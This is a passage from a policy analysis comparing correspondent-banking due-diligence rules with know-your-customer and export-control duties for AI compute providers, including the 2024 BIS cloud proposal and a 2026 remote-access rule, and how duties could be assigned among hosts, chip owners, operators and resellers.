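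The certificate does not protect a bank that has reason to doubt it. FindLaw's January 2025 text reproduces the deadlines for certification and for doubtful information. The other deadlines come from another chapter of the FFIEC manual, and most of them fall under a separate section, 31 CFR 1010.670.

| Event | What the US bank must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| It opens a correspondent account for a foreign bank | Obtain the certification or equivalent documents, or close all of that bank's correspondent accounts | 30 calendar days |
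| It already holds a certification | Obtain a new one | Three years from the last |
| It suspects that certified information is wrong and starts to verify it | Obtain confirmation or a correction, or close the accounts | 90 calendar days |
| A federal law enforcement officer asks in writing for the records of owners and agents | Hand them over | 7 days |
| Its federal regulator asks for records on its money-laundering controls or on a customer | Make them available | 120 hours |
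| The Treasury Secretary or Attorney General gives written notice that a foreign bank has defied a subpoena or lost a court challenge to it | End the relationship | 10 business days |

A bank that closes accounts because it has not obtained a certification or cannot verify one must do so within a "commercially reasonable" time. Until then, it may process only the transactions needed to wind them down.

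The power in the last row lets the government itself trace customers through the chain of banks. The Treasury Secretary or Attorney General can demand records from any foreign bank that has a US correspondent account, including records kept abroad. A 2020 law extended these demands beyond the correspondent account to any of the foreign bank's accounts under a qualifying investigation. Under the same law, a foreign bank that challenges a demand in court must win to keep its US account, whereas previously it only had to start the challenge. A US bank that fails to end its relationship with the foreign bank after official notice faces a penalty of up to $25,000 a day.

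A US bank that closes an account under these provisions is not liable to anyone for the closure, so neither the respondent nor the nested banks can sue it for lost business. This protection is a good precedent for legislators who want companies to act quickly against a customer, but it also makes closing a doubtful account safer than keeping it.

### Relying on another bank's check

Reliance means accepting another company's customer check in place of one's own, under stated conditions. The New York bank in the example isn't relying on the local bank in this sense, because the furniture maker isn't its customer and it has no check of its own to replace. If the furniture maker opened an account there, the New York bank would have to identify it, and only then could it ask to use the local bank's file.

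FATF's Recommendation 17 lets countries permit a bank to rely on another company for three tasks: identifying the customer, identifying its ultimate owners, and understanding the purpose of the relationship. These do not include monitoring the account afterwards. The relying bank must obtain the necessary information immediately and be able to get copies of the documents without delay. Supervisors must oversee the other company. The relying bank remains responsible for the result, including any errors in the other company's file.

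The Basel Committee adds conditions for relying on another company's checks, such as a written agreement, periodic reviews of those checks and a willingness to end the arrangement if they are poor. It treats a chain of reliance, in which one company relies on a second that relied on a third, as an added risk, and some countries prohibit such chains. Each link adds another company that may have made a mistake and moves the relying bank further from the original documents.

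US law on identity checks is stricter about who may do the checking. Under 31 CFR 1020.220, a bank may rely on another financial institution for a shared customer if it meets three conditions, set out in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*:

1. The reliance is reasonable under the circumstances.
2. The other institution must have an anti-money-laundering program under US law, and a federal financial regulator oversees it.
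3. The other institution signs a contract that requires it to certify every year that it has implemented its program and will carry out the specified checks.

The second condition rules out the local bank in the example, along with most banks that operate only abroad. A US bank with such a customer has to check the customer's identity itself, however well the foreign bank is supervised. In exchange, the relying bank gets better protection than under FATF's approach. When the Treasury and the bank regulators adopted the rule in 2003, they said that a bank that met the conditions would not be responsible if the other institution failed to do its part.

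A bank can also hire an agent to make the checks. The agent follows the bank's procedures, so its work legally counts as the bank's. The Basel Committee notes that agents usually face fewer restrictions on who may act, and that some have no anti-money-laundering duties of their own. Unlike reliance, which requires a supervised partner, an agency arrangement can therefore use an unsupervised one if the bank writes the procedures, audits the work and remains responsible for any failures.

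### Changes through 2026

The reliance conditions were unchanged in the official text of 20 July 2026, and that section was last amended in 2020. In May 2025 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that writes these rules, proposed renewing the shell-bank rule's record-keeping requirements without change. FinCEN estimates that 104 US institutions hold correspondent accounts, according to regalert.today's *FinCEN Proposed Renewal of Information Collection on Prohibition on Correspondent Accounts* (2025).

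The rules for banks' general anti-money-laundering programs, which include the correspondent checks, are less settled. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), proposed in April, would amend them, and the Federal Reserve issued a matching proposal in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the proposals would have banks concentrate on higher-risk customers, and the Federal Reserve would focus its enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. A bank that missed one nested account might then be less likely to be penalized than one that never asked about nesting.

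In August 2026 FinCEN also ended the requirement for US companies to report their ultimate owners to the government. The FDIC (2026), a federal bank regulator, announced that on 17 November FinCEN proposed changes to banks' own duty to check their customers, with comments due 60 days after official publication. The proposal would change how often banks collect information about the owners of business accounts, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Anyone copying the ownership checks into a law on computing power should therefore look up the final version first.

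### Two penalties in New York

In September 2017 the New York State Department of Financial Services fined Habib Bank, Pakistan's largest bank, $225 million. Habib's New York branch acted as a correspondent, clearing dollar payments for other banks, and US rules treat such a branch as a US bank. The Department found that the branch had handled billions of dollars for Al Rajhi Bank, a large Saudi bank, without adequate controls against money laundering, including checks on who was using Al Rajhi's account.

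The branch's monitoring also failed in other ways. At least 13,000 payments may have lacked information that the branch needed to screen them properly. The branch also kept a list of supposedly safe customers whose payments skipped normal screening, and at least $250 million went through that way. The Department had sought a penalty of nearly $630 million. Under the settlement, Habib paid the smaller sum and gave up its New York licence, which ended its business there.

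The Department fined Deutsche Bank $150 million in July 2020 over its dealings with the financier Jeffrey Epstein and its correspondent accounts for two foreign banks, FBME Bank and the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank. Danske's Estonian branch had handled about €200 billion for non-resident customers between 2007 and 2015, much of it suspicious. The branch belonged to a licensed European Union bank, and both Danish and Estonian authorities supervised it. Supervision is a condition for trusting a respondent bank's checks, but in this case it wasn't enough to make them trustworthy.

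In both cases the regulator acted against the correspondent bank for weak monitoring of its direct customer, and it did not need a rule requiring the bank to identify all of that customer's customers.

### Banks' withdrawal from correspondent business

Stricter checks may also lead banks to drop customers. Rice, von Peter and Boar of the Bank for International Settlements reported in 2020 that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments through them grew. This can leave a small country's banks with only one or two routes for sending dollars abroad, or with none unless they nest in another bank's account.

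FATF uses the term "de-risking" for banks ending or restricting business with whole countries or classes of customer to avoid risk rather than manage it. It worries that the money will move into channels with little or no regulation, where authorities see less of it. Nesting can have a similar but milder effect. A small bank that loses its New York account may regain access through a regional bank, and the New York bank then knows less about it than before.

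People disagree about how far the cost of compliance caused the decline. Banks have blamed large fines, conflicting rules and the fear that regulators expected them to check their customers' customers. FATF agrees that these played a part, but says there were many other causes, including low profits, damage to reputation and a reduced appetite for risk after the financial crisis. It cites a 2016 survey that found some banks had left purely because the business was unprofitable.

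Profit and compliance are hard to separate as reasons for closing an account. Suppose a correspondent bank earns $40,000 a year from a small respondent bank and spends $50,000 a year checking it. The correspondent will close the account because it loses money, but it loses money only because of the checks, so a survey could record either reason. Rice and colleagues found that banks had retreated more from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit finance, which suggests that risk mattered. That finding doesn't show how much of the effect came from the cost of checks, fear of fines or reasonable caution about bad customers.

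A check that costs about the same for every respondent burdens small ones most, which matters for anyone designing similar duties. Shared questionnaires and databases reduce that cost, and because FATF declines to require checks on customers' customers, it doesn't grow with every nested bank.

### How far the comparison with computing power holds

Several features of the banking rules would work in a compute chain with little change. A cloud operator could require each customer to disclose whether it resells, as the Basel Committee wants respondents to disclose nesting, and a yes-or-no answer is easy to obtain. The operator could also ask a reseller about one suspicious customer without investigating the rest. The test for payable-through accounts has a close counterpart too, because a customer who receives the operator's login credentials from a reseller can control the operator's machines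 directly. A law could require the operator to know who that customer is, even if it required less where the reseller runs the service itself.

The shell-bank ban would suit resellers too. A reseller may legitimately own no machines, but an address, a full-time employee, business records and an authority able to inspect them are modest requirements for a company that sells large amounts of computing power. The operator could verify most of these before the customer's first job. Regular certification, a short deadline after official notice and protection from lawsuits for companies that cut off service would also work well for computing, as would the government's power to demand records from a foreign bank as a condition of its US account. That power would let investigators identify an end customer without requiring every supplier to do so in advance.

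The most important part of the banking model that does not carry over to compute is supervision of the intermediary. The New York bank can stop at the regional bank because the regional bank has an inspector, duties of its own and a licence it could lose, as Habib did. Many compute resellers have none of these. If a law gave operators a duty to check their direct customers but left resellers unlicensed, an operator might check a reseller thoroughly and still have no reliable information about the end customer. A reliance arrangement like the US one would fail the second condition. An agency arrangement, in which the reseller follows the operator's procedures and the operator answers for mistakes, could work sooner, but operators would accept it only if they could audit the reseller.

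A correspondent bank also has more information than a chip operator. A payment message can include the names of the payer, the recipient and the banks between them, and the correspondent sees every payment that passes through its accounts. A job on a rented chip doesn't come with similar information about the parties involved. The operator may see one large account belonging to a reseller and be unable to tell whether one customer or fifty are using it. Resellers could provide similar information by giving each end customer a separate identifier that the operator can see, but a law would have to require it.

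Colocation hosts resemble a correspondent bank even less. They cannot see individual jobs, so they could not fulfil a duty to monitor transactions. They are closer to the landlord of a bank's offices, and the law on correspondent accounts gives landlords no role in checking payments.

Banks' deadlines would need to change as well. A payment is usually over before anyone asks about it, so the inquiry serves to report that payment and prevent the next one. A large training run can last for weeks, which gives an operator time to ask questions and stop it. But with a 90-day period for confirming doubtful information, many runs would end before the operator had to act. The definition of an account would also cause a problem. Banking rules exclude isolated transactions because one payment rarely matters much, but a single rental of computing power may be all a developer needs.

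Finally, in both industries a small number of companies serve many users. This helps a government reach those users, but it also lets a few companies shut them out. If every reseller costs the same to check, operators will have a reason to keep the large ones and drop the small ones, even if the small ones have done nothing wrong.

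## How US rules have divided the duty for compute

For years, US export law required a licence to ship certain advanced chips to China, but not to rent the same chips to a Chinese customer if they were in a data centre elsewhere. The Commerce Department has since written two sets of rules about who might be renting. In January 2024 it proposed customer checks like those banks use, mainly to catch hackers, but never finalised them. In November 2026 it issued an export rule, now in force, aimed at Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries. The two sets of rules give the duty to different companies, and neither fits a colocation host well.

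### Renting out chips was not exporting them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the export regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and notes that BIS took a similar view of software. A company could let people abroad run a program on its US server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

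Under this approach, the need for a licence depends on what crosses the border. A customer who rents a chip sends it instructions and gets results back, but the chip stays in its rack. Suppose a developer in Beijing wanted 2,000 advanced chips. A seller needed a licence to ship them there. A Japanese cloud company could buy the same chips, install them in Osaka and rent them to the developer, and the renting required no licence.

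BIS tightened the rules on shipments first. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China. The rest of this section calls all of these "restricted countries". The requirement applies even if the company receiving the chips is somewhere else, as BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company's Japanese subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from a Japanese-owned cloud.

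Under the guidance, issued on 31 May, data centers that had already received chips without a valid licence did not have to stop using, storing or servicing them until BIS gave further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

BIS had also begun to attach customer checks to individual licences. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, the final recipient of certain chips shipped to China or Macau must check its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. This puts the duty on the company that has the chips, but only if they were shipped under a licence.

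### Who counted as a provider in the 2024 proposal

The January 2024 proposal responded to a different problem. Hackers had rented American servers to spy and steal data, then moved to new ones before investigators caught up. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), BIS explained that foreign resellers made this worse because they might not keep track of who their customers were. An investigator with a valid legal order could reach the reseller and still not learn the customer's name.

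The proposal covered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a customer rents processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources and runs software of its choice on them. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the regulatory text in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. A provider was any "United States person" that offered IaaS. The term covered companies organized under US law, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. The definition did not mention foreign subsidiaries, which commenters had asked BIS to leave out.

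The definition plainly covered bare-metal lessors, since it gives bare-metal servers as an example. It doesn't mention colocation, where tenants run software on their own machines. A host that sells internet access does supply a network, but a network alone doesn't give the tenant anything to run software on. *Cloud Services Compliance* (Bombach, Brennan and colleagues, 2024) quotes BIS's description of the covered services as those whose customer "does not manage or control the underlying hardware", whereas a colocation tenant manages and controls its own hardware.

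The proposal therefore almost certainly didn't cover a host that only rented out space. If the host also rented out servers, as INCOMPAS's broader description of colocation allows, the proposal would have covered that part of its business.

Passive owners were harder to classify. The proposal treated an IaaS product as American if a US person owned it, but a company became a provider by offering the product, not merely by owning the chips. A financing vehicle that leased chips to an operator that managed them would have looked more like an equipment lessor than a cloud provider. If the vehicle instead leased the chips to a developer and paid a contractor to keep them running, it would have had a much weaker argument that it was not a provider.

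### The identification program

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. For a new account, the work went roughly as follows:

1. Find out whether the customer is a US person, along with every individual who owns at least 25% of it or has substantial control over it. If all of them are, the checks end here.
2. Collect each foreign customer's and foreign owner's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the internet addresses from which they use the account.
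3. Verify their identities before opening the account, through documents or by other means.
4. If this fails, follow the program's written procedures for refusing, restricting or closing the account.
5. Keep the records for two years after the account closes or someone last uses it.

The proposal defined a customer as whoever contracts with the provider for an account, so each provider would have had to check only its direct customers. A US cloud selling to a US reseller could have stopped its checks at the reseller. The reseller also counted as a provider and would have had to check its own customers, though its supplier could have agreed to let it use the supplier's program instead of writing one.

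Providers would also have had to report to the Commerce Department when they knew of a transaction with a foreign person to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Unlike the identification program, which required only information that a seller can ask a customer for, this report required knowing what the customer was doing with the machines, and a bare-metal lessor often doesn't know that. BIS expected providers to describe the tools they used to detect such training, but the definition covered lessors even if they had no such tools.

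### Section 7.303 and the foreign reseller

Foreign resellers were outside the definition of a provider, so section 7.303 placed its requirements on their American suppliers. Each supplier had to require its foreign resellers to run an identification program. The supplier also had to collect information about those programs, certify them to the Commerce Department once a year, and notify the department before it began to supply a new foreign reseller.

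The supplier had ten calendar days to hand over a reseller's written program when the department asked for it. If the supplier knew that a reseller had not fixed the problems the supplier had found, it had 30 calendar days to end the relationship. It also had to end the relationship if continuing would otherwise increase the risk of malicious use.

The American cloud company would have had to do much of the supervising that regulators do in banking. BIS kept some powers over the company, including assessing its compliance and requesting an audit, but had no comparable direct power over the reseller.

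The proposal was unclear about resellers that bought from a foreign reseller. In its explanation, BIS described a foreign reseller as someone with an account at a US provider, which leaves out a company that buys from another reseller. The regulatory text required only an account opened for the purpose of resale, so it may have included that company. Under either reading, the first reseller would have had to check the second as a customer, but it did not clearly have to make the second check its own customers. A flow-down clause, which obliges a customer to impose the same duty on its own customers, would have removed the doubt.

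Section 7.303 contained a smaller slip of the same kind. One paragraph required resellers' programs to include periodic rechecks of customer information, but the paragraph setting the standard that suppliers had to enforce omitted the rechecks. A supplier that relied on the second paragraph could have believed that its resellers complied even if they did no rechecks.

Companies would have had a year to comply after a final rule. Bombach and colleagues put the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and the criminal penalties at up to $1 million, 20 years in prison, or both. The Commerce Secretary could exempt a provider from the identification rules after finding that it followed good practices against abuse. A supplier could obtain the same exemption for a particular reseller.

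### Objections to the proposal, and its status

BIS had received 21 comments on an earlier notice in 2021. Commenters said cloud companies had no common set of customer records, though most companies asked for an email address and a means of payment. Several commenters doubted that the checks would work against hackers who knew how to get around them, and others expected foreign customers to move to foreign clouds. In response, BIS let each company fit its program to its size and risks, and offered the exemptions.

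These doubts returned in 2024. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, accepted the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* but argued that the measures would not achieve it. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, were more favorable. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, they called customer identification an important step despite its limits. They wanted BIS to delay monitoring AI models until US allies adopted matching rules.

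The most important objection for a compute chain is that section 7.303 would have made a US supplier answer for a foreign reseller's customer checks while the reseller kept the records. Bombach and colleagues listed the difficulty of investigating and correcting abuse at a foreign reseller among the proposal's unresolved problems, along with the commercial cost of cutting one off. The 30-day deadline did not remove that difficulty, because it depended on the supplier learning of a failure. Even a supplier that never learned of one would have had to certify the reseller's program every year.

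The proposal never became a final rule, and AGORA still lists it as proposed, so for now no cloud company has to run the program. The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. The duty to report AI training and the specific instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers both came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The general duty to identify foreign customers came from an earlier order, signed in January 2021, which also calls for procedures to verify a "lessee or sub-lessee". A new proposal could probably rely on that wording to cover a reseller's customers.

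### The export rule of November 2026

The next attempt used export controls. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it has bound companies since 19 November 2026 even though BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Its official documents refer to "super intelligence" chips because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

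The rule adds a new section, 15 CFR 744.24, to the export regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its terms in some detail. A company needs a licence when all of these are true:

- It exports advanced chips or the servers that contain them, sends them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
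- The equipment will go to work in a data center that provides computing power to or for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in a restricted country.
- The amount provided exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's power: trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.
- The company has "knowledge" of this at the time of the transaction.

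The limit corresponds to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips and applies both to single sites and to data centers linked into one system. BIS will review licence applications case by case. The control also covers related software and technology. Companies cannot use the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts.

The rule controls the chips, and whether someone needs a licence depends on who is renting them. It does not treat renting itself as exporting. In Wiley's reading, BIS has narrowed its old position considerably but not overturned it entirely. For instance, a cloud provider that rents a restricted company fewer chips than the limit still needs no licence under this section.

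The approach also seems to leave out data centers in the United States. The licence requirement applies to exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, and BIS describes its target as overseas data centers. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, the chips don't leave the country. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have required the Virginia operator to identify that customer, but the new rule doesn't appear to.

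### What a company has to know

The export regulations define knowledge broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen (15 CFR 772.1). The government can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. An operator that receives payments from Beijing for a Singaporean customer and decides not to ask why may therefore have knowledge. An operator that makes reasonable inquiries and receives convincing lies probably doesn't.

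BIS expects data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers as part of complying with the export rule. Weak checks violate the rule mainly when they lead to an unlicensed transaction, whereas under the 2024 approach a provider without a written program would have broken the rules even if all its customers were harmless. The export rule gives companies more freedom but makes it less clear when they have done enough.

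Cloud companies may have to look at more than the licence test requires. Whether they need a licence depends on where the customer, or the customer's ultimate parent, is headquartered. The due diligence that BIS describes extends to any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in a restricted country. A Singaporean developer with a 15% Chinese shareholder would normally pass the headquarters test, but the cloud company is apparently still expected to identify the shareholder.

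The words "direct or indirect" also apply to access, where they matter more. The rule covers a data center that gives a restricted company access through someone else, so adding a reseller does not take the arrangement outside the rule. This comes closer to a look-through duty than the 2024 proposal did.

The knowledge requirement still keeps this from being a full look-through duty. Suppose an operator in Osaka rents 1,000 H100s to a Tokyo reseller, which rents them all to a developer based in Beijing. If the reseller disclosed the developer, the operator needs a licence. If the reseller named a Japanese university and nothing seemed out of place, the operator probably lacks the required knowledge and hasn't committed a violation. If the reseller refused to name anyone, the operator has to judge whether its ignorance would look deliberate. A large order from a reseller with no visible customers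 is a good reason to ask who will use the chips.

Unlike correspondent banks, cloud operators have no official statement that they can limit due diligence to their direct customers, so cautious operators will probably ask every large reseller for its customers' names.

### When the use changes after delivery

Chips can stay in service for years and customers change much faster, so a check at the time of shipment soon goes out of date. The rule therefore also requires a licence if an overseas data center later starts to provide computing power above the limit to restricted companies, directly or indirectly, even if the chips have not moved. The requirement applies because the export regulations treat a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty applies whether or not the person who has the chips took part in the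 original sale.

BIS names those responsible as "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". The phrase covers many companies, but does not settle which of them should act. Take the Osaka example again, and add a leasing company that owns the chips and a landlord that owns the building. When the Tokyo reseller signs up the Beijing developer, the four companies stand as follows:

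- The operator runs the chips and can apply for a licence, but may not know about the developer.
- The reseller knows about the developer, but neither owns nor operates the chips.
- The leasing company owns the chips, but hears about customers only if its lease requires the operator to report them.
- The landlord sees that its tenant is drawing plenty of power.

If the operator has been deceived, the reseller may be the only company with knowledge. Whether anyone has broken the rule then depends on whether the reseller is a "party making the transfer". There is a good argument that it is, since its contract changed who uses the chips. But the reseller could answer that it transferred nothing, because it sold a service and never had the chips. BIS could settle this by naming resellers in the final version.

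The opposite problem arises when all four companies know, because each could then assume that another has applied for the licence. A legislator who borrows this wording should specify which company applies first and what the others must see before they carry on.

### Whether a host that owns no chips is bound

A host that only rents out space probably does not need a licence under section 744.24. The requirement applies to exporting or transferring chips, and the host does neither. Its tenant decides who uses the machines. The phrase "other party making the transfer" also suggests that BIS meant owners and operators who make the transfer themselves.

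There is also a reasonable argument that "owner" includes hosts. The word could mean the owner of the data center, which in ordinary speech is the host. BIS also tells "data centers" to check their customers, without distinguishing the company that owns the building from the one that runs the computers. If so, a host would at least have to check its tenant. The argument is much stronger for a host that leases out servers, imports equipment for its tenants or manages their machines, because such a host does some of what the rule regulates.

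An older provision binds the host either way. General Prohibition Ten, in 15 CFR 736.2(b)(10), forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, use or service an item covered by the export regulations while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. A host arguably stores its tenant's servers, and its technicians may service them. If the landlord in Osaka learned that its tenant was serving the Beijing developer without a required licence, it would risk violating the prohibition by continuing to host the servers. Passive owners and their lenders face a similar risk because the prohibition also covers financing.

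This requires the host to act on what it knows, but not to find out who its tenant's customers are. Deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge here too. Since a host normally sees only power, cables and visitors, it will rarely learn enough for the prohibition to apply unless someone tells it.

The table compares the two sets of rules. "Plainly" means the wording leaves little room for argument, and "arguably" means a careful lawyer could take either side.

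| Company | 2024 proposal (never in force) | 2026 export rule (in force, for chips abroad) |
|---|---|---|
| Colocation host | Not covered, unless it also rents out servers | Arguably covered as "owner" of the data center, but probably not if it only rents out space |
| Passive owner | Arguably covered, but probably not if the operator manages the chips | Plainly covered if it ships or transfers chips knowing of the restricted use; arguably covered if the operator changes the use later |
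| Bare-metal lessor | Plainly covered if a US person | Plainly covered as operator |
| GPU cloud | Plainly covered if a US person | Plainly covered as operator |
| Reseller | Plainly covered if a US person; if foreign, bound through its US supplier | Arguably covered as "other party making the transfer" |
| End customer | Not covered, except as the person checked | Not covered by the licence duty if it only rents |

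The 2024 proposal and the export rule both cover the companies that run the machines. The proposal dealt with resellers explicitly, while the export rule does so only by implication. However, the export rule contains more that applies to companies that own chips without running them.

### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centers that were already providing computing power above the limit to restricted companies when the rule came out must obtain a licence to continue. They have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or they "face future export restrictions". Applying by then may not be enough if BIS is slow to issue the licence. Morrison Foerster locates this deadline in section 744.24(b)(3).

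The threatened loss of access to new chips would badly hurt a GPU cloud that needs them every year. It would matter less to a passive owner that bought its chips once and plans to collect rent until they wear out. BIS also applies the deadline to the "data center", so the landlord, the chip owner and the operator again have to work out which of them should apply.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts shown to users of online shops and social media. BIS exempted these systems on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The duty therefore depends on what the chips are doing, which many of the companies bound by the rule can't see. A bare-metal lessor knows how many servers it rents to a Chinese retailer, but it has to rely on the retailer to say what they are used for. The retailer could also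 train a language model on the same machines when they are not recommending products. A contract that limits the permitted use and allows an audit would help, as would the workload monitoring described earlier, but neither would give complete assurance.

The same rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter, or whoever else makes the transfer, files regular reports on the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. For these five countries, the chip's seller therefore takes on some of the reporting that the 2024 proposal gave to cloud companies.

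### Criticism of the rule, and the bill in Congress

The rule's origin has drawn criticism. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered the rule and written its text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The drafters' unfamiliarity with BIS rules might explain some of the loose wording about owners and operators, though BIS's own 2024 proposal also had drafting problems.

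Morrison Foerster describes several of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that served restricted companies remotely as "contestable". Companies had a published position from 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing cloud capacity fell outside the export regulations. If BIS now treats some of those arrangements as violations, General Prohibition Ten could create problems for the operators and for the hosts, lenders and service companies involved. The firm also lists the size limit and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for public comment, and suggests that operators with several sites consider serving restricted customers from separate ones.

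BIS defends the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". A restricted company already needed a licence to receive the chips, so in the agency's view it should not be able to get the same computing power by renting them elsewhere. That is a good explanation of why renting should matter, but it doesn't tell a landlord or a leasing company what it has to do.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would amend the 2018 export-control law to give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access to controlled items. A rule under such a law could regulate the act of giving access, instead of moving a chip or changing its use. The company selling the access would then be the natural applicant for the licence, even if it owned no chips. The rule could also cover chips that never leave the United States. A host that supplies only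 space and power would have a stronger case for being excluded.

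## Assigning duties to colocation hosts, chip owners and bare-metal lessors

The November 2026 export rule can apply to an owner, an operator or another party, but it leaves open which of them must act. A new law, or the terms of an AI licence, could settle the question with one of four rules:

- Each company checks its direct customer and nobody else.
- The company nearest the end customer carries the whole duty.
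- The company that controls the hardware looks through any resellers to the end customer.
- All the companies are jointly liable if someone misuses the chips.

The Osaka example from the previous section helps compare them. A landlord owns the building, a leasing company owns the chips, and an operator rents whole servers to a reseller in Tokyo. Suppose the reseller's customer is now a developer that needs an AI licence but doesn't have one, and signs up under a false name.

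### Why suppliers get the duty at all

None of the four companies trained the unlicensed model, so a government needs a reason to hold them responsible. The usual reason comes from *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), which uses that word for private parties that can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to sign false accounts. Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability was likely to work only under four conditions: penalties on the wrongdoer are too weak by themselves, the gatekeeper lacks enough reason of its own to step in, it can stop the misconduct even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier, and it can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

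Large-scale computing meets the first two conditions fairly well, because a developer abroad may be out of reach of fines, and a supplier that gets paid loses little when a customer misuses its chips. Whether it meets the third depends on how many suppliers the law covers. The companies in Osaka differ most on the fourth, because the reseller can learn the developer's name cheaply and the landlord can't.

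Gatekeepers also have well-known weaknesses. For example, they may try harder to escape liability than to prevent the wrong, and they depend financially on the clients they watch (Tuch, 2017, *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*). A supplier that depends on one buyer as heavily as CoreWeave did on Microsoft in 2025 can't judge that buyer neutrally. Duties to report and to stop service should therefore depend on facts that leave the supplier little discretion, such as a missing licence or an official order.

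### Each company checks its direct customer

The strongest argument for this rule is that every company already has a contract with the party it must check, so it knows who pays, can ask questions before signing, and can refuse to renew. The rule also keeps customer lists private. Cloud companies often compete with the resellers they supply, so a reseller that had to name its customers to its supplier might soon lose those customers to it.

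FATF takes this approach for most correspondent accounts, and the Commerce Department took it in its 2024 proposal.

In Osaka, the landlord and the leasing company would both check the operator, the operator would check the reseller, and the reseller would check the developer. Only the last of these four checks concerns the developer, so a careless or dishonest reseller can let the developer get its chips even if the other three companies do their checks perfectly. Banks can tolerate this weakness because respondent banks have supervisors, which most resellers lack.

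### The company nearest the end customer does everything

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, even if another party is more to blame. Bearing the cost gives that party a reason to take the precautions that are worth their price, and nobody else has to spend money on the same problem.

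None of the main American proposals for AI chips relies solely on the seller that deals with the end customer, though that seller is usually the cheapest cost avoider for checking names. The Tokyo reseller has to take the developer's details and payment anyway. Giving it the entire duty would produce one file and one company to hold responsible. This would suit landlords, chip owners and operators, whose contracts can already try to pass all compliance down to the customer.

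One reason is that, under Calabresi's test, different duties fall to different companies. The reseller can get a customer's name at the lowest cost, but the operator can get machine records at the lowest cost and is the only one of the two that can always switch off a server. A small reseller may also have too little money for a fine to matter. If it has $50,000, a $10 million penalty deters it no more than a $50,000 one, and its owners can start again under another name.

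The main problem is that a developer trying to avoid scrutiny can choose who checks it. It can look for the reseller that asks the fewest questions, or set up its own reseller and be that company's only customer.

### The company controlling the hardware looks through

The best argument for placing a look-through duty on the hardware's operator is that a developer can choose its reseller but can't use a chip without going through the company that runs it. The operator also holds the usage record that is hardest for a customer to falsify, and it can cut off access during a rental.

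Egan and Heim (2023) made an early, detailed proposal of this kind in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to require "compute providers", mostly cloud companies, to check their customers. Microsoft had already called for something similar. The threshold for checks would initially be about the amount of computation that went into leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training had reportedly cost about $50 million. Egan and Heim expected this to cover only a handful of models in 2023.

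Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The provider collects the customer's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. For key staff and beneficial owners, it also records date of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an identity document.
2. It compares these with government registries, and asks in general terms what the computing power is for.
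3. During the rental, it watches for orders that outgrow the stated project and for use that doesn't match it, such as training by a customer that said it would only run finished models.
4. It reports customers that fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible signs include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than leading models use.
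5. It keeps records of the large rentals it provided or refused.

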